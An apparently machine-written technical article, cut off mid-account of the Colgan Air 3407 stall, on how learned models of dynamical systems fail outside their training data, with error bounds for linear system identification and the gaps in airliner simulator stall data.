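# Learned models of dynamical systems outside their training data: failures, safety risks and error bounds

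## How a dynamics model is learned from data, and where it can go wrong

System identification is the branch of engineering and statistics that builds mathematical models of changing systems from recorded measurements. Engineers have identified linear systems this way since the late 1950s, and machine learning has since extended the practice to systems as complicated as human metabolism and the atmosphere. But the measurements cover only the conditions under which they were taken. A controller, planner or forecaster may have to use the model in conditions where there is little data, and in an aircraft or an insulin pump, the resulting errors can be fatal.

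The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it now, and the input is whatever a controller or operator applies to it. A pendulum with a motor at its pivot has two numbers in its state, the angle and the angular velocity, and one input, the motor's torque. A dynamics model is a function f that predicts the next state from the present state and input:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

Here x is the state, u is the input, and k is the time step. *Control-Oriented System Identification*, a survey of the field by Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), also defines a control law, a rule that computes the input from the state. When a controller applies this rule, it forms a closed loop with the system, in which each state helps determine the next input and therefore the next state.

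To fit the model, the engineer takes a record of N steps and searches a family of functions for the f that makes the average squared one-step error as small as possible:

(1/N) × sum over k of ‖x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k))‖²

The one-step error is the difference between the state the model predicts from the current measured state and the state that actually followed. Averaging this error over the record weights each state and input by how often it occurs there. These frequencies make up the training distribution, and a condition absent from the record has no weight in the fit. Even the best fit leaves some error because of noise, outside disturbances or a poorly chosen model family. A small error is weak evidence that the model is accurate if the record lacks excitation, the variation in input and state needed to distinguish one candidate model from another.

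The families differ mainly in how much the engineer assumes beforehand. A linear model sets x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and fits the entries of the matrices A and B. Sparse equation-finding methods, such as the widely used SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), start from a library of candidate terms such as powers and sines and keep the few that fit the data. A Gaussian process uses an assumed measure of similarity between points to give a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. A neural network composes many simple adjustable functions and can approximate almost any f over the region that the data cover. Physics with learned parts keeps the known equations and fits the rest. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Machine Learning-Augmented Hybrid Simulation* (Zhao and Li, 2024) studies fluid simulators that compute most of the flow equations directly and use a learned model for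 the computationally demanding pressure step. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) adds a neural correction to a compact symbolic law. Huang points out that prediction error alone does not determine how much of the motion to attribute to the law and how much to the correction.

Before anyone uses the model, the engineer validates it, normally by comparing its predictions with data left out of the fit. Those data usually come from the same experiments as the training data.

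### A pendulum fitted on small swings

Gravity accelerates a pendulum back towards the position where it hangs at rest, in proportion to sin θ, where θ is its angle from that position. If an engineer fits a linear model to data containing only swings up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the model has to replace sin θ with a constant times θ. Least squares gives a constant within about half a percent of 1, so θ itself is a good enough approximation for these swings.

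| Angle (radians) | True gravity term, sin θ | Linear model, θ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 2 | 1.091 |
| 3.5 | −0.351 | 3.5 | 3.851 |

At 2 radians, with the pendulum well above the horizontal, the model predicts more than twice the real pull of gravity. Past the upright position, at about 3.14 radians, the predicted pull has the wrong sign, so the modelled pendulum falls back the way it came instead of continuing down the far side. A controller that set its torque to cancel the modelled gravity would push in the same direction as real gravity there. Validation on a held-out fifth of the small swings would not detect these errors, because the model's largest error on those swings is again about 0.001.

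A similar example in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within about one percent of it between −π and π but diverges wildly outside that range. A neural network trained on the sine over that range had an error of 0.3% inside it and 156% between π and 3π. The same network, given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both places. The two networks had the same training error, but the second included a structural assumption, which is something the modeller accepts as true of the system before looking at the data. Here, the assumption was that the function repeats. If the true function had been the polynomial, the second network's error outside the training range would have been 99.8%.

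They also prove a limit on what testing inside the window can achieve. If two candidate functions have a root-mean-square difference of d on the window, and n measurements have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then no test on those measurements, including cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n · d / 2σ) of picking the right candidate. Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For the pendulum, θ and sin θ differ by about 0.0005 over small swings, so a hundred measurements with noise of 0.01 give a ceiling of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten thousand measurements raise it to 99%. Small swings therefore provide some evidence for the sine, but only someone who has thought of the sine can test for it, and many other functions match it over small swings but differ from it over larger ones.

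The choice of model family therefore matters much more outside the training data than inside it. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) reports, for another oscillator, that sparse equation-finding keeps working beyond the training range if its library contains the true terms, while neural networks are generally unreliable there. A library with the wrong terms can be worse than a network. In the experiment of Aguilar and colleagues, SINDy without the periodic inputs fitted the training window almost perfectly but was off by more than 9,999% beyond it.

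### How one-step errors accumulate

Most uses of a dynamics model require predicting more than one step ahead. A rollout is a long prediction made by feeding each predicted state, including any error in it, back into the model to predict the next state. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) writes this as repeated application of the model f, once per step.

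*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019), a guide for practising engineers, gives the simplest case of error growing over a rollout. The true system adds a constant C at each step, and the model omits it. The model's one-step predictions are always wrong by C, but a rollout is wrong by Ct after t steps. The guide shows the same pattern with real data from two connected water tanks. A Gaussian process model of the tanks had an error of 0.057% when predicting one step ahead and 4.62% when simulating the water level from the pump voltage alone.

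In general the growth depends on a Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its argument moves. Let L be this constant for the model with respect to the state, let e be the largest one-step error, and let E(k) be the gap between rollout and reality after k steps. The next gap has two parts. The model starts from a state that is already wrong by E(k), which contributes at most L·E(k), and it would have erred by up to e even from the right state. So

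E(k+1) ≤ L·E(k) + e

With no error at the start, the gap is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two, and e(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series over H steps gives

E(H) ≤ e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply He when L = 1. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) contains this derivation, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has an earlier version for models that predict probabilities.

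Take e = 0.01 and H = 50. For L = 0.9 the bound is about 0.1, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. For L = 1 it is 0.5. For L = 1.1 it is 11.6, which for an error in radians is nearly two full turns, so the bound no longer limits the angle at all. The last two values of L are realistic. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, with thirty readings a second and velocity in suitable units, the small-swing linear model has L = 1, and the true motion near the upright position has an L of about 1.1. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) says values above 1 are the norm for chaotic systems and for robots that make and break contact. It proposes instead training a model to predict the distant state in one jump, which avoids the feedback of errors but requires learning a harder function.

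These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. The weak point of the formula is e, which in the derivation above has to hold at every state the real system passes through. *Beyond Myopic World Models* uses the Lipschitz constant of the true system instead, so e has to hold at every state the rollout passes through. In either case, an e measured on the record can't be relied on once those states leave the record. For the pendulum model, the error in the gravity term grows from 0.001 to 1.1 as the angle increases to 2 radians, while L stays at 1. Zhao and Li describe how, in their fluid simulations, a small error moves the simulated flow to a state unlike the training data, where the learned part is less accurate, and the larger error there moves the flow further off. They use the term "distribution shift" only when the distance between the true and simulated distributions grows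 at least exponentially.

### Three sources of distribution shift

More commonly, the term covers any difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the model is used. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use the term for several different things. They sort shifts by which part of the interaction changed. Three sources of shift matter most for a dynamics model.

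New starting conditions are the plainest. Somebody releases the pendulum from 2 radians when every swing in the record began below 0.2.

A change of controller is harder to spot, because the system and its starting conditions can both stay the same. If the training data came from an operator who kept the pendulum low and the new controller swings it upright, the model is used on states that its data doesn't cover. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) estimates the size of the effect when a neural network replaces the controller that generated the data, provided the loop remains stable. The network's errors add a constant push at each step, and the system settles away from its nominal path by about 1/(1 − Φ) times that push. Here Φ is the fraction of a small deviation that remains after one step (in several dimensions, Φ is a matrix and 1/(1 − Φ) becomes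 the matrix inverse (I − Φ)⁻¹). With Φ = 0.9, a push of 0.01 at each step moves the system by about 0.1.

An unfamiliar input can have this effect even without feedback. Schoukens and Ljung fitted a model to an electronic circuit that behaves like a weight on a stiffening spring, and it did well on further data of the same kind. They then drove the circuit with a sine wave of slowly changing frequency. Its peak amplitude and power spectrum were almost the same as before, so a check on the size of the input would not have detected the problem. Near the resonant frequency, the output grew large, the state left the region that the training data covered, and the errors there were much larger. In their hydraulic clutch example, models fitted on random signals failed completely, and even became unstable, on the spiky signals that the controller's designers later applied. Adding spikes to the input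 in the experiment used to collect the training data fixed this.

Model predictive control uses the model to plan a sequence of inputs some steps ahead, applies only the first, then measures the new state and plans again. These measurements keep errors from accumulating over long stretches. But each plan still comes from a search through the model's predictions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a search can exploit the model's errors.

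The third source is a change in the system itself, as when a pendulum's rod is lengthened or its bearing begins to stick. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) isolates this source by keeping the task, the possible states and inputs, and the starting conditions fixed, and changing only what happens next from some states and inputs. Old measurements remain accurate after a change of starting conditions or controller, and new ones can fill the gaps. But after the system changes, old measurements can mislead even at states they cover well, and any error bound based on them no longer applies. A method that handles one source may fail on another. In experiments by Wibowo and colleagues, the ranking of learning methods depended on which part changed, and no method ranked first in every case.

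### Noise, missing data and error bounds

Noise is the variation that remains when somebody repeats an experiment from the same state with the same input, such as the jitter of an angle sensor. More data reduce its effect on the fit. If a single reading has noise of 0.01, the mean of a hundred independent readings has noise of about 0.001. Ignorance due to missing data does not shrink this way. With a million more small swings, we could estimate the linear model's slope precisely, but the model would be just as wrong at 2 radians.

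*From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) shows the second kind of uncertainty without the first. It trained ten neural networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on noise-free data. The networks agreed inside the training region and tended to disagree outside it, whatever the region's size. The paper concludes that a learned model generalises only if it has the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data and if the data determine its parameters. That is a reasonable condition for exact prediction, but safety requires less, because an engineer can work around an inexact model if there is a known limit on its error.

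An error bound is such a limit. A complete one gives the largest possible gap between model and system, the states and inputs over which the limit holds, the probability that it holds, and the assumptions behind it. In the pendulum example, the functions θ and sin θ each change by at most 1 per radian, so the error between them changes by at most 2 per radian. An error of 0.001 at 0.2 radians can therefore grow to at most about 0.2 at 0.3 radians and 3.6 at 2 radians. The actual errors at those angles are 0.0045 and 1.1. The bound holds everywhere, but it is loose a short way from the data and nearly useless far from them. It also requires knowing the limit of 2 per radian, which came from physics and could not have been established from any amount of data on small swings.

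The error bars from a standard fit are too small when the model is too simple, according to Schoukens and Ljung. The usual formula treats whatever the model fails to explain as noise unrelated to the input, but the leftover error of an overly simple model depends on the input. For a straight line fitted to the cube of a Gaussian input, the true variance of the slope is seven times the calculated one. On a wing in a wind tunnel, eight repetitions with different random inputs gave a spread about three times the theoretical value. Schoukens and Ljung know of no theory that corrects this, and advise engineers to repeat the experiment with varied inputs and look at the spread directly.

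Average error on test data offers even less protection, because it weights each region by how often it appears in the recorded data, and a closed-loop system visits those regions with different frequencies. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) treats a learned controller's error as a disturbance generated within the feedback loop, so stability depends on the size of the error across all the states the loop can reach. A model that is wrong by 1.1 at one state in ten thousand and exact at all the others has a root-mean-square error of only 0.011, but a controller that holds the system at that one state encounters the full error at every step.

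## A linear system identified from a single record

Error bounds are best understood for linear systems with a state that engineers can measure directly. Suppose the true system is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where t counts the time steps and w is random noise, independent from step to step. The engineer has one unbroken record of T steps. Least squares picks the matrices Â and B̂ with the smallest total squared one-step error.

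With a single state and no input, the system is x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t), and the estimate has a simple formula:

â = sum of x(t+1)x(t) / sum of x(t)²

Substituting ax(t) + w(t) for x(t+1) gives the error:

â − a = sum of w(t)x(t) / sum of x(t)²

The numerator contains the noise and the denominator measures the excitation. Mann and Wald proved that for long records this error is approximately normal with variance (1 − a²)/T (recounted in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022). For a = 0.9, the standard error is about 0.044 after 100 steps and 0.0044 after 10,000.

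That variance does not depend on the size of the noise, because without an input the noise is the only source of excitation, and doubling it also doubles the state. A system is also easier to identify when its state decays slowly. With a = 0, the standard error after 100 steps would be 0.1, more than twice the figure for a = 0.9, because the effect of each noise term would disappear after one step.

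With several states and inputs, let z(t) be the state and input stacked into one vector of d entries, and let Θ be the matrix [A B]. The error is again noise divided by excitation:

Θ̂ − Θ = (sum of w(t)z(t)ᵀ) × V⁻¹, where V = sum of z(t)z(t)ᵀ

For the data matrix V and any unit vector v, vᵀVv is the system's total squared movement along v. The smallest eigenvalue of V is this total in the direction where the system moved least. If this eigenvalue is near zero, the record barely determines some combination of the entries of A and B, even if the system moved far in every other direction.

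### A guarantee for a finite record

Mann and Wald's result is exact only in the limit of an infinite record. Matni and Tu (2019), in *A Tutorial on Concentration Bounds for System Identification*, present a theorem for finite records that Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2018. It has three assumptions:

1. The noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.
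2. There are a block length h, a probability p and a positive definite matrix G such that, for every direction v and whatever the past, the size of vᵀz is at least √(vᵀGv) with an average probability of at least p over the next h steps.
3. There is a matrix G′, at least as large as G in every direction, such that with probability at least 1 − δ the average squared movement in every direction v is at most vᵀG′v.

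If the record is long enough, meaning

T ≥ (10h/p²) × [log(1/δ) + 2d log(10/p) + log det(G′G⁻¹)]

then with probability at least 1 − 3δ

‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ ≤ (90σ/p) × √{ [n + d log(10/p) + log det(G′G⁻¹) + log(1/δ)] / (T λ) }

Here n is the number of states, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G, and ‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2023) reduces results of this kind to a rule of thumb. Once T exceeds some multiple of dimension + log(1/δ), the error is proportional to the noise times √((dimension + log(1/δ))/T), so halving the error takes a record four times as long.

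The proof splits the error into two factors:

‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ ≤ ‖(sum of w(t)z(t)ᵀ) V^(−1/2)‖ × 1/√(smallest eigenvalue of V)

The first factor contains the noise. Each w(t) is independent of the z(t) that multiplies it, so the terms largely cancel. A large state magnifies its own term but also enlarges V, so this factor grows at most like the square root of a logarithm as the data grow.

The second factor requires a lower limit on the excitation. One way to get it is to treat states far apart in time as nearly independent, but the resulting bounds get worse as a approaches 1, because the influence of past states fades more slowly. Simchowitz and colleagues used only the fresh noise added at each step. Given the past, the next state of a system with Gaussian noise is Gaussian with mean Ax(t), so in any direction it has at least a 30% chance of being one standard deviation or more from zero. The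 probability that this happens too rarely over the record shrinks exponentially with T/h. To cover all directions, the proof applies this argument to a finite set of directions spaced closely enough to control those in between. The size of this set grows exponentially with d, which is why the minimum record length grows in proportion to d.

Tsiamis and colleagues checked by simulation that dependence between successive states adds little error. They compared single records from systems with 25 states against independent samples of the same spread, and the errors were about equal even when the slowest part of the state kept 99% of its value at each step. They also describe a matching lower limit, which shows that no other method could work with far less data than least squares across a whole class of such systems.

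For a = 0.9, noise of standard deviation 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem with h = 1 and p = 0.3 requires about 1,900 steps before it applies. After 10,000 steps it guarantees an error below about 11, while the actual error is below 0.009 in 95% of records. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take about 130 million steps. The theorem shows how the error depends on dimension, noise and record length, but its constants make the bound too loose to certify a controller.

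A bound computed from the record itself is much tighter. For one state, the method that Tsiamis and colleagues describe gives

|â − a| ≤ √{ 8σ² (1 + V₀/V) log(5√(1 + V/V₀)/δ) / V }

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is the sum of x(t)² and V₀ is any positive number chosen beforehand. After 10,000 steps, V is about 52,600. With V₀ = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.03, between three and four times the error that 95% of records stay within. The engineer has to know only an upper limit on the noise.

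### When feedback hides the system

Both bounds become useless if the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix is zero, and ordinary feedback can make it exactly zero. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), so that a = 1.2 and b = 1. Without an input, a deviation grows 9,100-fold in 50 steps, so an operator has to control the system while recording it. Suppose the operator always applies u = −0.7x. The record then follows

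x(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.7)x(t) + w(t) = 0.5x(t) + w(t)

and the data determine only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. The pair a = 0.85, b = 0.5 satisfies this equation too. It makes the same prediction as the true pair at every step, so it has the same error on the record and on any held-out data from the same controller. Ten times as much data would not help, because every point (x, u) lies on one line through the origin.

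Suppose an engineer wants to use less control effort and changes the input to −0.1x. The wrong model predicts that deviations shrink to 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 of their size at each step. In the true system, they grow by a factor of 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The model predicts that after 50 steps a deviation will have shrunk to about 1/70,000 of its original size, but in the true system it will have grown 117-fold.

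The same thing happens with matrices. Fattahi, Matni and Sojoudi (2019) point out in *Learning Sparse Dynamical Systems from a Single Sample Trajectory* that if the input always equals the state, the data determine only the sum A + B. Records of insulin doses have a similar problem because patients choose their doses based on their blood sugar.

### Adding excitation without breaking safety limits

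The usual remedy is for the engineer to add random noise v to the input, so that u = −0.7x + v. The points (x, u) then spread out around the line, and a and b can be estimated separately. If v has standard deviation s and the system's noise has standard deviation 1, the standard error of b after T steps is 1/(s√T). With s = 0.1, it is 0.1 after 10,000 steps. Reducing it to 0.01 takes either a million steps with the same s or 10,000 steps with s = 1. The larger noise raises the standard deviation of the state from about 1.15 to 1.63, so the system strays further from where the operator wants it.

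An engineer can also design the whole input sequence to excite the weakest directions most, or run many short experiments that each restart the system. Restarts make it possible to identify even an unstable system, because each experiment ends before the state grows too large. But Fattahi and colleagues note that a power grid is far harder to reset than a robot arm.

Many of the theorems assume Gaussian inputs, which are unbounded and could occasionally be dangerously large. Fattahi and colleagues also prove their result for bounded random inputs. *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any controller, including nonlinear ones that change over time, as long as the states and inputs stay bounded and the controller adds independent random excitation. This matters because controllers that enforce safety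 limits are usually nonlinear even when the system is linear. The error still falls in proportion to 1/(s√T) when the excitation is small.

Li and colleagues simulated a system with a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, disturbances between −1 and 1, and limits of ±10 on both state and input. Larger excitation generally gave smaller errors, but above some level the safe controller could no longer find a plan that respected the limits. The error was also smaller when the controller followed a moving target than when it held the state near zero, because the changing target excited the system without additional noise.

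An adaptive controller repeatedly re-estimates the system and recalculates its settings while it operates. When it works well, the state hardly moves, so the new data contain little excitation. Noise can then push the estimates along the undetermined direction (the line a − 0.7b = 0.5 in the example above) without visibly increasing the prediction error. Eventually the controller derived from those estimates fails to stabilise the true system, and the state swings violently. These swings excite the system, the estimates recover, and the cycle can begin again.

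Control engineers studied this behaviour, known as bursting, in the 1980s. Anderson (1985) attributed it to signals that did not persistently excite the system. Espana and Praly (1993) showed that bursts can continue even with a persistently exciting signal if it has too little energy. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) derived a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimation methods when excitation is insufficient. In a later review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) draws the general lesson that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change that the adaptive algorithm recommends may destabilise the system.

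### From a parameter bound to a controller

A bound on the parameters turns a single estimate into a set of possible systems. A robust controller works for every system in the set. Suppose the estimates are â = 1.2 and b̂ = 1, each correct to within 0.1, and the controller applies u = −gx. The next state is a − gb times the current one, plus noise, so deviations die out if a − gb is between −1 and 1. If the estimates were exact, any gain g between 0.2 and 2.2 would work. To work for every system in the set, g must be between about 0.33 and 1.91. With a gain of 0.25, a − gb is 0.95 for the estimates, but if a is 1.3 and b is 0.9, it is 1.075 and the state diverges.

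If the record comes only from the controller u = −0.7x, the set is the entire line a = 0.5 + 0.7b. Under a new gain g, the factor is 0.5 + (0.7 − g)b. If b has no limit, only the original gain, g = 0.7, keeps this factor between −1 and 1 for every system on the line.

When the state has limits, robust model predictive control can use the set to plan a safety margin. The controller that Li and colleagues tested plans a path for a nominal model and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain every path the true system might take. In their example, the nominal values are a = 1.1 and b = 1, each with a possible error of 0.1. With states and inputs up to 10, these errors can move the next state by up to 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. Disturbances add up to 1, and the added excitation up to s. If feedback removes each deviation after one step, the tube extends 3 + s on either side, and the planned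 state must stay within 7 − s of zero. Reducing both parameter errors to 0.01 would narrow the tube to 1.2 + s on either side. More excitation during the experiment therefore reduces the range available to the planned state at first, but better estimates later restore some of it.

### Borrowing data from a similar system

For cases where there is no time to collect a long record, *Learning Dynamical Systems by Leveraging Data from Similar Systems* (Xin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) adds data from a second system, such as a simulator, another vehicle of the same model, or the same machine before a fault. Each added data point gets a weight q in the least-squares fit. The error bound has one part due to noise, which shrinks as the total amount of data grows, and another due to the difference between the systems. As added data accumulate with q fixed, the bound approaches the size of this difference,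 because the fit comes to describe the second system.

For a single state with a = 0.9, estimating a from 50 steps of data gives a standard error of about 0.062. An estimate from 2,400 steps of a similar system with a = 0.95 has a standard error of only 0.006 but a bias of 0.05, so its error is slightly smaller on average. With 10,000 steps from the true system, the direct estimate would be accurate enough that the similar system's estimate would have more than ten times its error.

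Xin and colleagues simulated two systems with three states and two inputs, which differed by 0.1 in one entry of A and one of B. With 50 samples from the true system, weighting the borrowed data between 0.3 and 1 could give smaller errors than ignoring them or relying on them almost entirely. With longer records from the true system, a fixed weight of 1 became worse than no borrowing, but a weight that shrank as the record grew continued to help. The researchers also give an error bound that engineers can compute for different weights to choose the best one. The bound requires an upper limit on the difference between the two systems, which is a structural assumption when it comes from prior knowledge.

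### What the guarantee owes to linearity

If the system is linear, an error of at most ε in Θ causes a prediction error of at most ε times the length of z, at every state and input. In the a = 0.9 example, a record of 10,000 steps rarely goes much beyond 10 on either side of zero. If the parameter error is at most 0.0044, the prediction error at x = 1,000 is at most 4.4, even though that state is about a hundred times further from zero than anything in the data. The bound holds so far from the data only because the engineer has assumed that the same A and B apply everywhere.

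For the small-swing pendulum that assumption is false, so even a very narrow confidence interval around the slope does not limit the error at large angles. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2024), in *Data-conforming data-driven control*, call this kind of extrapolation premature generalisation beyond data. They note that it also undermines robust control. Suppose an engineer finds a set of models consistent with the record and designs a controller that stabilises all of them. The new controller moves the system to different states, where a nonlinear system may behave like a linear model outside the set. The guarantee was correct for a linear system, but it doesn't apply to this one. (Bounds for nonlinear systems need other assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary.)

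Their alternative is to design the new controller so that the system stays where the data are. They start from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that finds the feedback gains with the lowest average cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. For any gains, the fitted linear model predicts a long-run covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the states will spread and in which directions. The record has its own covariance matrix Σ_data. Ramadan and colleagues add a penalty to the cost:

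γ × (sum of the squared entries of Σ − Σ_data)

A larger γ keeps the states closer to their distribution in the record. The problem remains convex, so standard software can find the best solution quickly.

They tested the method on a system with two states:

x₁(t+1) = 0.98x₁(t) + 0.1x₂(t) + x₂(t)²/9 + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.95x₂(t) + 0.1u(t) + w₂(t)

The initial controller held x₂ close to zero, where its square is tiny, and a linear model fitted the 500-step record well. The method calculated new gains from this record, which were then used to control the system for 2,000 steps. Ramadan and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times and counted a run as stable if both states stayed within 50 of zero. The table also gives a tipping point for the gains from one example run, calculated from the equations without noise. This is the value of x₁ at which the system can balance between returning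 to zero and diverging.

| Penalty weight γ | Gains on x₁ and x₂ | Tipping point in x₁ | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard method) | −0.50, −2.03 | 9 | 23.4% |
| 20 | −0.18, −2.31 | 58 | 83.7% |
| 100 | −0.18, −3.05 | 88 | 93.2% |
| 1,000 | −0.21, −4.42 | 120 | 98.5% |

The standard controller fails because it reacts strongly to x₁ and only weakly restrains x₂. When x₁ is large, it drives x₂ well below zero to bring x₁ down. This works in the linear model, but the true system also has an x₂² term, which is positive whatever the sign of x₂. Beyond the tipping point, this term raises x₁ faster than the linear term lowers it. The 500-step record contained almost no information about the x₂² term.

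In a second test, the effect of the input also depended on x₁. Matching only the distribution of the states was no longer enough and kept at most 45.5% of runs stable. Matching the joint distribution of states and inputs kept 99.7% stable, compared with 15.1% for the standard method.

The penalty improves safety but reduces performance. It moves the gains towards those of the initial controller, which was not chosen for efficiency, and in the second test the gains from the joint version were nearly the same as the initial ones. Ramadan and colleagues give no figure for the loss, but their published gains allow an estimate. Without the squared term, the gains for γ = 1,000 would give x₁ a variance about 50% higher than the standard gains would, and the average squared input would be more than twice as large. Ramadan and colleagues argue that the standard controller's low predicted cost is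 often meaningless in a nonlinear system, because the state diverges and the real cost is unlimited. They suggest starting with a large γ and lowering it gradually as new data come in.

The method also has no error bound for the nonlinear system. It predicts how far the states will spread using the fitted linear model, whose accuracy is itself in doubt. Of the 1,000 runs with the largest penalty, 15 still became unstable. The method also requires a safe initial controller, and it can keep the system near the recorded states only if the operator is free to stay there.

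## Airline simulators and the missing data on stalls

A pilot recovering from a stall has no choice but to fly outside the range of the recorded data. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at so steep an angle that the flow separates from their upper surfaces and lift falls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. Airline pilots practise this in simulators, so the simulator's dynamics model has to reproduce motion that few people have measured in a real airliner.

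### How a simulator computes motion

Two angles describe how the air meets the aircraft. The angle of attack, α, is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, seen from the side, and the sideslip angle, β, is the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, seen from above. Engineers put a scale model in a wind tunnel and measure the forces and turning moments on it at many combinations of these angles. They then divide out the air density, airspeed and size of the model to get coefficients for the full-size aircraft, which they can adjust to match flight tests.

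Cunningham, Shah and colleagues, in *A Generic T-tail Transport Airplane Simulation*, compute the coefficient of the rolling moment, which tips one wing down, from a sum of this form:

C = C₀(α, β) + C₁(α, β, ailerons) + C₂(α, β, rudder) + C₃(α, β, spoilers) + C₄(α, β) + D(α, p)·p + R(α, r)·r

C₀ is the moment with the controls centred, and the next three terms add the effects of the control surfaces. C₄ is an asymmetry that can roll the aircraft even without sideslip or control input. The symbols p and r are the roll and yaw rates, scaled by wingspan and airspeed, and D and R give the moment each produces. All these quantities come from tables, and the program interpolates linearly between entries. Similar sums give the other moments and the forces. The program calculates the accelerations from these and steps the motion forward, 50 times a second in this simulator. A training session is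 therefore a long rollout with a pilot as the controller.

Tables that stop at the stall are a poor guide to what follows, because the damping term D·p can change sign beyond it. In normal flight, a wing that is moving down meets the air at a steeper angle than the other wing and gains lift, which slows the roll. Beyond the stall, a steeper angle can mean less lift, so the falling wing can lose lift and the roll accelerate. The pull of gravity on the pendulum changes sign in the same way past the upright position.

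### Where the measurements stop

According to *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions* (Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, 2005), manufacturers normally collected data for these tables by testing wind-tunnel models up to the stall and slightly beyond, but only with zero sideslip. They tested with sideslip only up to the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, and only at sideslips typical of a crosswind landing. A rectangular table also needs entries for high angles of attack combined with large sideslips, so engineers extrapolated or estimated them. Aircraft in loss-of-control accidents had gone far into this region.

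Manufacturers had little reason to collect data on stalls. They ran the tests to predict performance and pass certification, and simulator certification required very little beyond normal flight. Flight tests could not easily fill the gap either. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) includes a comment from the manufacturer Embraer that some full stalls are safe to test only with a device such as a tail parachute, which changes the recovery that the engineers want to measure.

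Even routine stall tests can be fatal. Two Hawker business jets crashed during post-maintenance stall tests, in February 2024 and November 2025, according to the business-aviation association NBAA (2026).

NASA and Boeing therefore returned to the wind tunnel. They tested models at 3.5% and 5.5% of full size, at angles of attack up to 85 degrees and sideslips up to 45 degrees either way. Foster and colleagues compared the results with the tables in an existing training simulator:

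| Quantity | Training simulator | Wind-tunnel result |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment | Extrapolates from 20° to 30°, then stays constant | Less stable than the extrapolation from 20° to 30°, more stable beyond 30° |
| Elevator effectiveness | Stays constant above 20° | Much lower |
| Roll damping | Omits large changes around the stall | Varies widely and becomes unstable at some angles |

At angles of attack between 20 and 30 degrees, the simulated aircraft would resist a deeper stall more than the real one, and its elevator would be too powerful. A pilot could reach these angles, since the aircraft stalled near 12 degrees and full nose-up elevator could hold it at about 25. The improved simulation went above 40 degrees with the weight far back and aggressive use of the controls. The wind-tunnel tests also showed that the rudder lost about two-thirds of its effectiveness by 30 degrees,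 and that uneven flow separation could make the aircraft roll at zero sideslip.

In a real stall test, the improved model reproduced yaw movements that the old one missed. Its overall accuracy is harder to judge, because small differences in control input gave very different stalls, and small errors in roll acceleration add up to large errors in bank angle. Foster and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the coefficients calculated from a flight recording with those in the tables, instead of expecting the simulated flight path to match the recorded one.

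Six years later, the International Committee for Aviation Training in Extended Envelopes (ICATEE) surveyed the problem. Its *Recent Aero Modeling Recommendations for Upset Training Simulations* (2011) lists the features a stall model needs, including weaker controls, loss of roll damping, sudden rolls, changes in pitch stability, and airframe shaking, which pilots call buffet. The committee knew of no simulator, even at Level D, the highest grade, that modelled all of them.

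### From an accident to a law

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a twin-engine turboprop, stalled on approach and crashed at Clarence Center, New York. Like many airliners, it had a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward. According to the FAA, the stall began at an angle of attack of about 14 degrees, and the aircraft rolled to a bank of about 50 degrees. The pusher activated at about 17.5 degrees. The pilot repeatedly pulled back against it, and the angle of attack peaked at about 27 degrees.

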